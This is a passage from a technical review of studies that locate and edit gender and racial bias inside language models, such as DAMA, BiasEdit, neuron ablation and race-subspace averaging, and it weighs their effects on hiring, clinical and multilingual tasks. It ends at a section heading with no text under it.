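Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether they are also the best place to change it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, already knew, and traced each one. They then used ROME, a method that rewrites the output matrix of a single MLP, to implant a false answer, such as that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. They tried each edit at nine different layers and scored it by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

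$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

If tracing showed where to edit, a layer's score should have been higher for facts with large tracing effects at that layer. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

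That last comparison is weaker evidence against tracing than it seems, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was very little variation for tracing to explain. The follow-up experiments are better evidence. Hase and colleagues tried three more editing methods and four more goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

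Their explanation is that every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a change at one layer can outweigh what other layers have added. Suppose the MLPs in layers 5 to 8 together add 3 logits to "Yes" for Tamika Williams. Tracing would find them, but a change to layer 20 that subtracts 3 logits whenever the same signal is present would close the hiring gap just as well. Layers 9 to 19 would still carry the signal, and the model might still use it for another output, such as a salary estimate. So an edit can close the gap even if the edited weights weren't the source of the bias, and the source may still be there.

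Tracing may still be useful for bias despite this result. Hase and colleagues asked whether the trace of a particular fact shows where to edit that fact, whereas studies of bias usually average over many prompts. ROME's usual layer, which works well, came from such averages. But the result does mean that a study needs to try the same edit elsewhere in the model before crediting the edit's success to localization.

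### Projecting gender out of the weights

*Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* introduced an edit called DAMA for LLaMA, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023. Its measure of bias separates stereotypes from facts. For prompts such as "The lifeguard laughed because", let *y* be the probability of "he" minus the probability of "she". The researchers fitted

$$y = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b$$

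where *x*ₛ is how strongly people associate the word with men by stereotype (0.6 for "lifeguard") and *x*_f is how far the word is male by definition (0 for "lifeguard", and close to 1 for a word like "king"). A good edit would bring *a*ₛ to zero and leave *a*_f alone.

Tracing the 7-billion-parameter model located the bias in two candidate places, the MLPs in layers 0 to 5 at the profession word and the MLPs in layers 18 to 25 at the last token. The researchers chose to edit the later layers because these seemed to carry less information about factual gender and because they expected the edit to generalize better to new professions.

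For each layer, they ran prompts about professions through the model and recorded what the MLP produced. They also calculated what the MLP would have to produce for the model to say "he", "she" or "they". A statistical method, partial least squares, then found the directions in the MLP's output that best connected the two. With *P* as the projection onto those directions, the new output matrix is

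$$W' = (I - P)\,W$$

so this MLP can no longer write anything along them. In the 7B model, DAMA removes 256 of 4,096 dimensions in each of nine layers.

| LLaMA model | Stereotype effect *a*ₛ | Factual effect *a*_f | WinoBias gap (points) | StereoSet score (ideal 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.235 → −0.005 | 0.320 → 0.038 | 40.3 → 31.5 | 71.9 → 69.3 |
| 13B | 0.270 → 0.148 | 0.351 → 0.222 | 35.7 → 31.1 | 71.4 → 68.6 |
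| 30B | 0.265 → 0.105 | 0.343 → 0.172 | 36.0 → 26.7 | 68.4 → 65.7 |
| 65B | 0.249 → 0.185 | 0.316 → 0.251 | 35.7 → 27.2 | 69.5 → 67.1 |

In the 7B model, the edit removed the stereotype on prompts like those used to build it, even for professions not included in those prompts. But more than three quarters of the WinoBias gap remained, and the StereoSet score barely changed. The edit also removed nearly all of the factual effect, although the researchers had deliberately left words like "king" out of the data used to build it. After "The boy stayed up because", the probability of "he" fell from 54% to 9%.

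The evidence on location is limited. The researchers tried two other methods on the same nine layers. MEMIT, a relative of ROME that spreads a change over several layers, left the WinoBias gap at 40.5. LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, cut it to 34.4 but nearly doubled the model's perplexity. So having the right layers is not enough. Tracing had also suggested that the last few MLPs work against the bias. In support of this, both the bias and the perplexity got worse when the researchers extended DAMA to the last two layers. But they reported no edit to layers 0 to 5, the other location that tracing had found.

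### Trying to keep the factual part

In *Dual Debiasing*, the same team (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) addressed the loss of factual gender with a second version of the method, 2DAMA. They replaced partial least squares with LEACE, which automatically determines how many dimensions to remove. They also ran prompts with 26 words such as "king" and "queen", and kept any dimension whose link to stereotypes was weak compared with its link to factual gender. They again edited only the middle-to-upper layers.

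The table shows how much of each effect remained, as a share of its value in the unedited model.

| Model | DAMA: stereotype / fact | LEACE without protection | 2DAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62% / 66% | 50% / 55% | 55% / 60% |
| Llama 2 13B | 41% / 50% | 40% / 49% | 49% / 64% |
| Llama 3 8B | 26% / 27% | 32% / 47% | 53% / 63% |

The protection clearly helped in the 13B model, where it preserved more of the factual effect than of the stereotype. In the other two models, it mostly weakened the whole edit. The results were better on WinoBias, where 2DAMA cut the gap in Llama 3 from 36.8 points to 18.7, as much as the unprotected edit did.

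In the 13B model, 2DAMA removed about 99% of the covariance between the MLP's output and the stereotype in each of the 12 edited layers, yet about half of the stereotype's effect on the pronoun remained. Some of this difference may arise because the test used new professions. But the edit changes only the output of these 12 MLPs, and earlier layers and attention heads can still add the stereotype to the residual stream. If they do, the located layers carried only part of the bias.

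Limisiewicz and colleagues also edited a translation model. In translations into Czech, the accuracy gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences fell from 26.3 points to 18.0, but the gap between male and female cases rose from 2.1 to 14.6. Sparing more of the factual dimensions limited that rise to 7.2, but it also reduced the stereotype gap less.

### Training a network to write the edit

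Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasEdit*, trained small "editor" networks to decide how the weights should change. For a pair of sentences such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" and the same sentence with "determined", they compute the gradient of a debiasing loss with respect to an MLP's output weights. The editor turns this gradient into a shift, which they add to the weights. The loss is

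$$\mathcal{L}_d = KL(P_{\text{stereo}}\,\|\,P_{\text{anti}}) + KL(P_{\text{anti}}\,\|\,P_{\text{stereo}})$$

where *KL* measures how far one distribution is from another. An edit to a fact makes one answer win, but this loss is symmetric, so it is lowest when the model treats both sentences alike. A second term, the retention loss, penalizes any change in the probability of the nonsense version ("fish"). Without it, GPT-2 Medium's language modelling score on StereoSet's gender items fell by 52 points instead of 9.

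The edited models came close to the ideal stereotype score of 50. For gender, Llama 3 8B went from 72.3 to 49.2 and Gemma 2B from 69.3 to 48.6. Xu and colleagues describe the effect on language modelling as small, but this understates the drop in Llama 3's score on the gender items, from 95.8 to 82.4. The model now ranked the nonsense word above a meaningful one in about 18% of comparisons, up from 4%. The editor also computed fresh edits from batches of the test sentences during evaluation. The scores therefore mainly show that the editor can even out the pairs it receives, which is easier than producing one model that is fair on unseen pairs.

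Of the bias edits described here, Xu and colleagues' comes closest to repeating Hase and colleagues' test. Tracing in GPT-2 Medium suggested that the MLPs in the lower layers contributed most to the bias, with a peak for gender at layer 5. But when Xu and colleagues edited the first three and last three blocks of four models, the upper blocks were the better choice. Edits to the lower blocks did much more damage to language modelling, especially in Mistral 7B and Llama 3. Xu and colleagues suggest that a change near the input disturbs everything later layers build on it.

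This doesn't quite refute the tracing. The peak, layer 5, lies outside the first three blocks, so they never edited it, and they report traces only for GPT-2 Medium, where the difference in damage was less marked. Their tracing also found a second site in the upper layers, at the token just before the stereotyped word. DAMA's tracing had found much the same pair of sites in LLaMA. In both studies, tracing narrowed the search to an early site and a late one, but the choice between them depended on how much factual gender each carried or how much damage an edit did.

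### Removing single neurons

Setting a neuron's activation to zero on every prompt has the same effect as deleting its outgoing weights, so it too can be a permanent edit. In *The Devil is in the Neurons*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that contribute to bias in BERT and RoBERTa, using prompts such as "The Gender of this lonely person is" followed by a blank. They applied the same kind of gradient attribution as Veloso and Schütze to the gap between the probabilities of two answers, |*P*(female) − *P*(male)|, instead of to the probability of one answer. A neuron that raises both probabilities equally scores zero, so the method spares neurons that only help the model talk about gender.

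The results for BERT depended heavily on which neurons Liu and colleagues zeroed. Zeroing all the neurons that mattered for either answer improved its stereotype score from 56.9 to 51.0 but reduced its language modelling score from 87.3 to 31.5. Zeroing only the neurons behind the gap between the two answers improved the stereotype score to 52.8 and left language modelling at 86.6. The same edit improved RoBERTa's stereotype score from 62.5 to 57.4, also with almost no loss of language modelling.

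In FairBERTa, a version of RoBERTa trained on text meant to reduce stereotypes, zeroing the located neurons cut one gender gap by 23%, and doubling their activations widened it by 29%. Changing the same number of randomly chosen neurons hardly affected the gap. The method had therefore found neurons that matter, though most of the gap evidently came from elsewhere. For a given pair of groups and type of adjective, the located neurons stayed largely the same when the wording of the prompt changed. Different pairs or types of adjective shared almost none, so an employer could not assume that neurons found with "lonely" would also matter for "competent".

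*Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2025) shows that neurons ranked as important for gender bias can be ones the model needs for unrelated tasks. In Llama-7B, the paper identifies "gender neurons" that respond in opposite directions to "nurse" and "guard". But the ten neurons ranked most important for gender bias also included two in layer 2 that respond to the marker that begins every prompt. Zeroing those two cut reading comprehension from 63.5% to 31.5% and arithmetic from 51.9% to 7.5%. The model answered "1" to "3+5=" because a later neuron that promotes "eight" had lost most of its activation.

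To avoid such neurons, Yu and Ananiadou collect 150 candidates and discard those that act mainly at the opening marker. They mask the remaining neurons one at a time to test the effect on bias and arithmetic, then edit the best 50. The table compares this method with other ways of choosing 50 neurons in Llama-7B. The first column is StereoSet's combined score, where 100 is ideal. The second is a difference between paired male and female sentences, where 0 is ideal.

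| Neurons edited | StereoSet combined | Gender difference | Reading | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 0.95 | 63.5% | 51.9% |
| Yu and Ananiadou's selection | 61.6 | 0.81 | 63.5% | 52.0% |
| Direct effect on the output only | 59.1 | 0.95 | 63.5% | 52.0% |
| Largest activations | 62.8 | 1.16 | 31.5% | 7.2% |
| Importance ranking without the filters | 70.4 | 0.73 | 28.5% | 2.0% |

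The model in the last row is ruined, even though it has the best results in the two bias columns. The filtered selection did no visible harm but removed little bias. Here localization was most useful for showing which neurons not to edit.

The comparisons with random neurons in Liu and colleagues' control and between rival rankings in this table show that some neurons matter more than others, but not that the located neurons are the best place to intervene. That assumption failed for editing facts. A direct test would apply one method, such as DAMA's projection, to the same number of layers at the located site and at several other sites, then compare the remaining bias at equal levels of damage to the model.

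### Edits to facts that change bias

Editing weights for reasons other than reducing bias can also affect how a model handles different groups. In *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) made thousands of edits to facts about individual people, such as their citizenship, gender or native language. They then tested the edited model on other people. For example, after changing one man's native language from Dutch to English, they checked whether the model gave a lower probability than before to English being Barack Obama's native language.

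Some of the damage was uneven across groups of people. Halevy and colleagues edited facts about people's citizenship in GPT-J with MEND, an editor-network method whose design BiasEdit follows. The model became less confident about the citizenship of Black people from African countries and East Asian people from Asian countries, but retained more of its knowledge about North American citizens. Halevy and colleagues suspect that the model had learned facts about North Americans more firmly because its training data covered them more thoroughly. The pattern depended on the editing method. Fine-tuning did the most harm overall, particularly for people from North America and Europe. Edits to gender and citizenship also made the models' longer descriptions of people more sexist and xenophobic.

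Halevy and colleagues' results are a good reason to repeat bias tests whenever a model's weights change, even if the change has nothing to do with bias. However, a model's lower confidence about someone's citizenship is not the same as unfair treatment, and the models they started from had not been debiased with a located edit.

### Whether the edit lasts

Companies often fine-tune a model after acquiring it, and this could undo an edit. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) describes such a reversal in two small models, DistilBERT and DistilGPT2, trained to recognize names of people, places and organizations. The experimenters deleted the neurons most important to the task, performance dropped sharply, and they then retrained the models. After two passes through the data, DistilBERT's average score was within 0.022 of its original level (on a scale from 0 to 1), and after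 eight it had matched or exceeded that level. The deleted concepts had reappeared in the remaining neurons of earlier layers.

Retraining rewarded these models for relearning to recognize names. Fine-tuning a debiased model on a company's past hiring decisions would likewise reward it for relearning the bias if those decisions favoured one gender among equally qualified candidates. Neutral data would reward relearning less. In the retraining experiments on biographies, much of the bias came back after subsampling but not after SHIFT, where the classifier could learn from profession alone.

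Liu and colleagues report what looks like a bias moving to earlier layers. They found almost as many bias neurons in FairBERTa as in RoBERTa, about ten on average in each. But 26.0% of FairBERTa's were in the two lowest layers, against 2.9% of RoBERTa's, and a smaller share were in the top layer. They conclude that the retraining moved the bias neurons instead of reducing their number. But the count doesn't measure how much bias is left, because it includes any neuron that scores at least a fifth as high as the strongest one. If every neuron's contribution halved, the count would stay the same. FairBERTa's stereotype score was in fact lower than RoBERTa's, at 58.6 against 62.5.

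A company could reapply an edit like DAMA after fine-tuning by multiplying its fixed projection matrix into the new weights. This would work only if the bias had returned in the same layers and along the same directions. Prama and colleagues found that fine-tuning can change which connections matter most, and what the name-recognition models had lost came back in earlier layers, where a projection applied to the upper layers would not remove it at its source. Locating the bias again in the fine-tuned model would be safer.

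## Whether an edit holds for new prompts, indirect cues and other languages

Even without retraining, an edit can fail if an employer's inputs differ from those researchers built it with, such as when the employer lays out applicants' details differently, removes their names or screens applications in German. The edit by Karvonen and Marks still worked when they moved it from artificial scenarios to real résumés and from names to colleges. Edits in several other studies transferred less well.

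### Searching for a race subspace

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) asked two small open models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, to make yes-or-no admission and hiring decisions about invented applicants. Each university applicant had a name, a grade average, and a number of student clubs and recommendation letters. Each job applicant had a name, a degree, years of experience and referrals. The names came from four lists of 100, one for each racial group ("Tamika" is on the Black list). Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with White names and 50% of those with Black names. Llama hired 83% of applicants with Asian names and 50% of those with White names.

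Warnings did not help. Telling Gemma not to discriminate increased its bias in both tasks, and telling it that ignoring demographics was very important made it reject nearly everyone. Most warnings made Llama accept nearly everyone.

To find where the models represented race, Nguyen and Tan used distributed alignment search, which looks for a subspace (a set of directions) by swapping activations between applicants. In one of their examples, the model rejects Gustavo, who has a grade average of 3.69, but would accept the same record under the name Mei. The experimenters run the model on another applicant, a Mei with an average of only 1.73. They then copy the part of that activation that lies in the candidate subspace into Gustavo's run:

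$$H(t)' = P_{\perp}\,H(t) + P\,H(s)$$

Here *H*(*t*) is the activation for the target, Gustavo, and *H*(*s*) is the activation for the source, Mei. *P* projects onto the subspace and *P*⊥ onto everything outside it. The swap succeeds if the answer becomes "Yes", the answer the model would give if Mei had Gustavo's record. The search adjusts the subspace so that as many swaps as possible succeed. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps that succeed on new pairs of applicants, where guessing would score about 50%.

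Accuracy was highest at the last token of the prompt, where Gemma reached 85% on admissions (layer 10 of 18) and 84% on hiring (layer 12). Llama's best was 72% to 74%. For every university in Gemma's admissions decisions, swapping the subspace worked better than swapping the whole activation, so the subspace swap was not just copying the decision about the source applicant.

High interchange accuracy doesn't prove that the subspace represents race itself. By the end of the prompt, the model may already have turned the name into a small push toward "Yes" or "No", and copying that push would give equally high accuracy. The subspaces are also large, at 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 of Llama's 3,072.

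### Averaging race away

Nguyen and Tan then gave every applicant the same values inside the subspace, namely the average over all races. To score the result, they put each set of qualifications under names from all four groups and took the standard deviation σ of the four decisions, counting "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0:

$$\text{bias score} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i$$

A profile contributes 0 if all four decisions agree, 50 if they split evenly, and about 43 if one differs from the other three. Gemma's original score of 13.5 on admissions therefore means that the name changed the decision for roughly 27% to 31% of profiles. The table shows how averaging affects the score and each group's acceptance rate.

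| Model and task | Bias score | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 13.5 → 5.8 | 58.0% → 59.5% | 49.8% → 62.8% | 51.8% → 61.8% | 62.0% → 57.5% |
| Gemma, hiring | 8.6 → 5.3 | 63.8% → 66.0% | 62.0% → 67.5% | 62.3% → 67.3% | 69.5% → 66.0% |
| Llama, admissions | 14.2 → 9.6 | 56.0% → 50.0% | 51.3% → 52.8% | 51.5% → 54.8% | 50.5% → 56.0% |
| Llama, hiring | 26.8 → 37.8 | 83.0% → 19.8% | 65.8% → 68.8% | 78.8% → 54.5% | 50.0% → 84.5% |

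The edit reduced Gemma's bias score by 58% on admissions and 38% on hiring, but White applicants went from the highest acceptance rate on admissions to the lowest. Llama's hiring decisions reversed almost completely and became more biased. Since averaging leaves no differences inside the subspace, the remaining gap must come from elsewhere in the model. Apparently the rest of Llama's activations favoured White names, and the subspace had outweighed that preference before the edit.

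Deleting the subspace instead of averaging it worked even better for Gemma's admissions decisions, with a score of 2.6. But in hiring, deleting it made Gemma reject everyone, and so did deleting 500 random dimensions.

### Moving the subspace to other prompts

Nguyen and Tan also tested whether a subspace found in one setting works in another. The next table gives the results of averaging for Gemma.

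| Subspace found on | Applied to | Bias score | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Hiring | 7.3 → 2.7 | +4.3 |
| Free text | Bulleted list | 9.5 → 3.1 | −37.2 |
| Race implied by name | Race stated | 22.3 → 4.8 | +20.5 |
| Hiring | Admissions | 11.9 → 8.3 | +0.4 |
| Bulleted list | Free text | 10.9 → 6.4 | +2.1 |
| Race stated | Race implied by name | 12.0 → 4.4 | +12.4 |

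The transfer from admissions to hiring looks like the clearest success, although deleting random dimensions at the same layer also cut the bias score, to 4.0, and raised acceptance by a similar amount. With the bulleted list, the score fell because Gemma accepted only about 4% of applicants, down from 41%. No transfer worked for Llama. In one case, its bias score fell to zero because it accepted everyone.

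Nguyen and Tan found that a subspace from the list prompt worked on the free-text prompt, but not the reverse. This puzzled them because the change of format seemed inconsequential. However, the free-text prompt also included an instruction to be very selective and gave the university's acceptance rate as 1%, while the list prompt gave it as 20%. These differences, rather than the format, may explain the result, since Karvonen and Marks found that an instruction to be selective can bring a bias back.

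Gemma had favoured applicants with White names, but when prompts stated race outright, it accepted only 19% of applicants described as White, compared with 57% to 71% of those in other groups. Averaging within the race subspace narrowed this gap, but replacing the entire activation with an average narrowed it about as much, so little of the improvement was specific to the race subspace.

### Why one edit transferred and the other did not

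The two studies differ in so many ways that their results don't contradict each other.

| | Nguyen and Tan | Karvonen and Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Where the edit acts | One layer, last token | Every layer, every token |
| How they found the directions | Search for a subspace that reproduces the effect of changing the name | Difference between two groups' average activations |
| Size of the edit | 500 or 1,000 dimensions | One direction each for race and gender |
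| Prompts used to find it | One template for each task and format | 116 scenario templates |
| Models | 2 and 3 billion parameters | 12 to 27 billion parameters |
| Test | Short invented profiles, four racial groups | Real résumés, two racial groups |

The failures of Nguyen and Tan's edit may come from its narrow placement, since later layers can still get information about the name from earlier tokens. The variety of the source prompts may matter just as much. Averaging a direction over 116 scenarios limits the influence of any one scenario's wording, while a search on a single template can fit the quirks of that template.

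No published experiment appears to separate these explanations. The closest evidence comes from *LLMs Silently Correct African American English (2026)*, which tested activation edits meant to reduce bias against that dialect. Editing four layers usually worked better than editing one, but the choice of layers mattered more than the number. The paper compared layers selected by causal tracing with random and middle layers, but didn't test the other differences in the table. An experiment could separate them by using one model and one set of résumés, finding directions by both methods, and applying each direction at one layer and at all layers.

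### Bias edges under a change of wording

If bias depended on a fixed circuit, small changes in wording should leave the circuit in place. Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) tested this in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, using edge attribution patching on GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2. For nationality, they used the prompts "Afghan people are so" and "As expected, Afghan people are so", repeated for 224 nationalities. For gender, they used "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" and "The doctor did a miracle, and everyone praised", repeated for 320 professions.

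For nationality, the two wordings shared few top edges, even though "As expected" barely changes the meaning. For gender, the two sentences shared many top edges despite their opposite meanings. Nationality and gender shared almost no top edges. As in the study by Prama and colleagues, the edges changed after fine-tuning, including fine-tuning on Shakespeare, which Chandna and colleagues say left the bias unchanged. Here too, some of the change may only reflect unstable rankings.

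Chandna and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias by replacing the activations on the top edges (400 to 3,000, depending on the model) with activations from a prompt about a word the models treated neutrally, such as "Emirati" or "broadcaster". The table shows the change in bias.

| Prompt | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Afghan people are so" | −36% | +9% | −9% |
| "As expected, Afghan people are so" | −30% | −71% | −35% |
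| "The doctor did a mistake…" | −22% | −3% | −29% |
| "The doctor did a miracle…" | −20% | −1% | −25% |

Adding two words to the nationality prompt changed the result for GPT-2 Large from a slight increase in bias to a large reduction. The main experiments don't include the most direct test of transfer, which would be to locate edges with one wording and edit them while running the model on the other.

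The edits also changed scores on two language tests, CoLA and a test of recognizing the names of people and places. In GPT-2 Small, the nationality edits lowered these scores by 13% to 23%, and the gender edits lowered them by less than 3%. In Llama-2, the edit for the "As expected" prompt cut the bias by 35% and changed both scores by 0.01%. This is evidence against a general claim that bias and language ability share the same edges. However, the experiment did not compare the selected edges with random ones. In the similar experiment by Prama and colleagues, editing random edges did about as much damage as editing the selected ones.

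### Racial cues in clinical notes

A doctor's note may describe a patient as African American, or it may only mention a Haitian birthplace or a Russian interpreter. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) asked whether three open models use the same neurons for direct and indirect cues. They trained separate probes on the two kinds of note, then searched the last four MLP layers for neurons whose output pointed in the same direction as a probe.

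The neurons found with direct cues only partly overlapped with those found with indirect cues. The direct-cue neurons mostly promoted words such as "Asian" or "African", while the indirect-cue neurons promoted more specific words such as "Vietnam", "Moscow" or "Caribbean". An edit based on prompts that state race could therefore miss some of what a model infers from a birthplace.

Hu and colleagues tested the neurons by asking each model to classify patients as White, Black or Asian from notes with only indirect cues. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Qwen2.5-7B made far fewer mistakes, but most of them were also White patients labelled as Asian. Mistral-7B's most common mistake was labelling White patients as Black. On the misclassified notes, the researchers then made the activations of the wrong label's neurons strongly negative by multiplying positive activations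 by −5 and negative ones by 5.

The edit worked better on the neurons found with direct cues, even though the notes contained only indirect cues. Editing those neurons eliminated the most common wrong label in all three models, and the share of correct answers reached 100% for Qwen, 75% for Mistral and about 80% for Llama. The same edit to the neurons found with indirect cues left some of the original errors. Hu and colleagues suggest that other parts of the network partly compensated, because many components can respond to a proxy such as a language, but they didn't test this explanation.

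The success with the direct neurons is better evidence about the models' output than about their inferences. Hu and colleagues had chosen neurons near the end of the network that promote words like "Asian", so driving them negative makes "Asian" a less likely answer whatever the model has inferred. In Llama, these neurons were already slightly negative on average when the model called White patients Asian, so they were already counteracting the error. The edit strengthened this effect but did not remove the error's cause. It might also make the model mislabel patients who are Asian, and the results on misclassified notes can't show whether it does. Stronger edits caused new problems. When the multiplier was 20, Qwen failed to give a usable label 63% of the time, and larger multipliers increasingly made Mistral call White patients Asian instead of Black.

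### One feature in simple and realistic tasks

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) tried a similar edit on two very different kinds of task, naming a patient's race and making a medical decision. In Gemma-2 2B and 9B, they looked for the sparse autoencoder feature that best predicted whether a hospital note was about a Black patient, although only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. In both models, the best feature responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use and incarceration.

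The feature could affect decisions. When Ahsan and Wallace raised its activation, the share of patients the model judged at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Features for White patients changed the share by at most 9 points. None of the models' explanations for these judgments mentioned race.

In the simple task, the models invented a patient with a given condition. Before any edit, most of these patients were Black. The table compares setting the feature to zero with asking the model to avoid stereotypes.

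| Condition | Share of Black patients | After an instruction | After zeroing the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse (2B) | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension (2B) | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids (9B) | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The realistic tasks gave the models a patient's hospital record or a description of someone in pain. Ahsan and Wallace changed only the patient's stated race, Black or White, and asked whether the patient was at risk of a condition or should get pain medication. In all five combinations of task and model, race shifted the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits by 0.15 to 0.51. This time they zeroed seven or nine race-related features, but the racial gap stayed the same in three cases. It shrank from 0.51 to 0.46 for fibroids and from 0.18 to 0.15 for gestational hypertension. Ablating features in five layers at once did no better. Simply instructing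 the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five cases and overcorrected in the other.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is concentrated in a few features in simple tasks but spread out and mixed with medical concepts in realistic ones. The type of output may also matter. In the simple task, the model has to output a race, so suppressing a feature for "Black" directly changes the answer. In the realistic tasks, race is part of the input and can affect the decision through many other features and layers. Hu and colleagues' best results also came from a task whose answer was a racial label. Success on such tasks is therefore weak evidence that an edit would make a hiring decision fairer.

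Editing does not reliably beat prompting either. Karvonen and Marks found that warnings failed and their edit worked, but here a one-sentence instruction did better than the edit on the tasks that matter most.

### Why names alone make a weak test

Many bias audits use names to signal race and assume that other signals would lead to the same conclusion. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice, where the correct advice never depended on race or gender. They signalled race through a name, an explicit label, earlier conversations with the user, or African American English, as in "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days."

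The kind of cue affected the answers more than the race it signalled. Tonneau and colleagues compared how cues changed the answers across prompts. These changes had a correlation of 0.98 between Black and White versions of the same cue, but an average of 0.66 between different cues for the same race.

In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three topics, at least two cues clearly showed racial bias in opposite directions. The same was true for gender. If we take the direction that most cues agreed on as correct, an audit with a single cue would get it wrong 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. Some of these errors may involve very small gaps. Names usually indicated the same direction as most cues, but they showed little difference between Black and White users, so an audit based on names could miss a bias that dialect would reveal.

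A cue can affect a model's answer even when the model doesn't appear to infer race from it. When asked to guess the user's race, OLMo-2 7B never answered "Black" for African American English, yet dialect affected its advice more than it affected the other two models' advice. An edit that neutralized race might leave this effect in place, because the model may be responding to the grammar rather than to an inference about the speaker. But a model's stated guess doesn't always reflect what it represents internally. The dialect comparison also used standard English as its baseline, which is not specific to White speakers.

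Removing names from résumés doesn't remove the information about ethnic background either. For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney, without names and with English as the only listed language. The versions differed only in a short section on interests and community activities, which could suggest an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Nine open models identified the intended background 76% of the time on average. They identified it every time when the hints were obvious, and between 9% and 69% of the time when the hints were faintest.

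This information had no detectable effect on screening. Any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. However, most models shortlisted everyone, which left little room for a gap in those decisions. The study shows that an edit should be tested on more than names, but also that a new cue is useful only if the unedited model treats candidates unfairly in response to it.

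Chen and Xiao also warn that comparing candidates side by side, one way to look for hidden bias after an edit, can mislead if the model has to pick one. When they forced the models to choose between two versions of a résumé, the models mostly picked whichever came first, and minority candidates appeared to be selected at only 0.39 times the Anglo rate. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time, and the apparent discrimination disappeared. A direct comparison of Williams and Baker should therefore allow ties and include both orders.

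### Bias neurons in four languages

Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, extended this kind of test to English, Chinese, German and Filipino. They adapted Liu and colleagues' method, which ranks neurons by how much they contribute to the gap between a stereotyped answer and its alternative, and set the 500 highest-ranked neurons to zero. They measured bias with ambiguous BBQ questions in each language, giving more weight to each model's strongest stereotypes. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 is the maximum.

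| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, all languages | 0.47 → 0.07 | 0.60 → 0.47 | 0.39 → 0.29 |
| English | 0.37 → 0.05 | 0.54 → 0.48 | 0.40 → 0.36 |
| Chinese | 0.62 → 0.12 | 0.62 → 0.46 | 0.38 → 0.21 |
| German | 0.21 → −0.01 | 0.58 → 0.37 | 0.55 → 0.52 |
| Filipino | 0.34 → 0.00 | 0.58 → 0.48 | 0.41 → 0.18 |
| Accuracy on general tests | 53.5% → 43.2% | 57.1% → 52.7% | 41.0% → 39.5% |

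The edit reduced bias in every language, but by very different amounts. In Olmo, it removed more than half of the measured bias in Filipino and about 5% in German. A company that tested the edit only in Filipino would badly overestimate the benefit for German applicants.

Llama had by far the largest reduction in bias, but it also lost the most accuracy (10.3 points, compared with 4.4 for Gemma and 1.5 for Olmo). This loss casts some doubt on Llama's bias scores, because a model that picks answers at random also gets a bias score close to zero on ambiguous BBQ questions. Llama still scored 43.2% on the general tests, so it was not answering everything at random, but the disambiguated questions would be a useful check.

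Gamboa and colleagues also selected neurons that were active mainly on stereotyped sentences. Zeroing these reduced overall bias by only 1% to 20%, and in German it raised Llama's score from 0.21 to 0.30. As in D'Souza's experiment, the neurons that responded to stereotypes were not necessarily the ones that produced them.

Gamboa and colleagues identified the top 500 bias neurons separately for each language and found that pairs of languages shared between 6.6% and 30.6% of them. The neurons are largely distinct, as they conclude, but the overlap is much larger than chance would produce. The lowest figure is 33 shared neurons, whereas two random sets of 500 from Olmo's roughly 352,000 would usually share one or none. English and Chinese shared the most neurons in all three models.

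Filipino generally overlapped least with the other languages, which Gamboa and colleagues attribute to its small share of the training data. But the Filipino prompts covered only gender and sexual orientation, while those in the other languages also covered religion, age, nationality, disability and social class. Different kinds of bias shared as few as 11.4% of their neurons, so the difference in topics alone could also explain the lower overlap.

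The neurons used for the table apparently came from prompts in all four languages together, so the results don't show whether an edit built in one language works in another. One could test this by using English prompts about gender to find neurons, zeroing them, and measuring gender bias and accuracy in Filipino. The low overlap suggests that much of the bias would remain, but if the shared neurons are among the most influential, the edit could transfer better than the overlap implies.

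## Whether reducing one bias raises another

The claims against Workday concern age as well as race and gender, but most of the edits described so far targeted one or two attributes and were tested on few others. An edit that closed the gap between Williams and Baker might make the model treat older or Muslim applicants worse. This effect, called spillover, is the most literal way a bias could move.

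### Early signs in Claude 3 Sonnet

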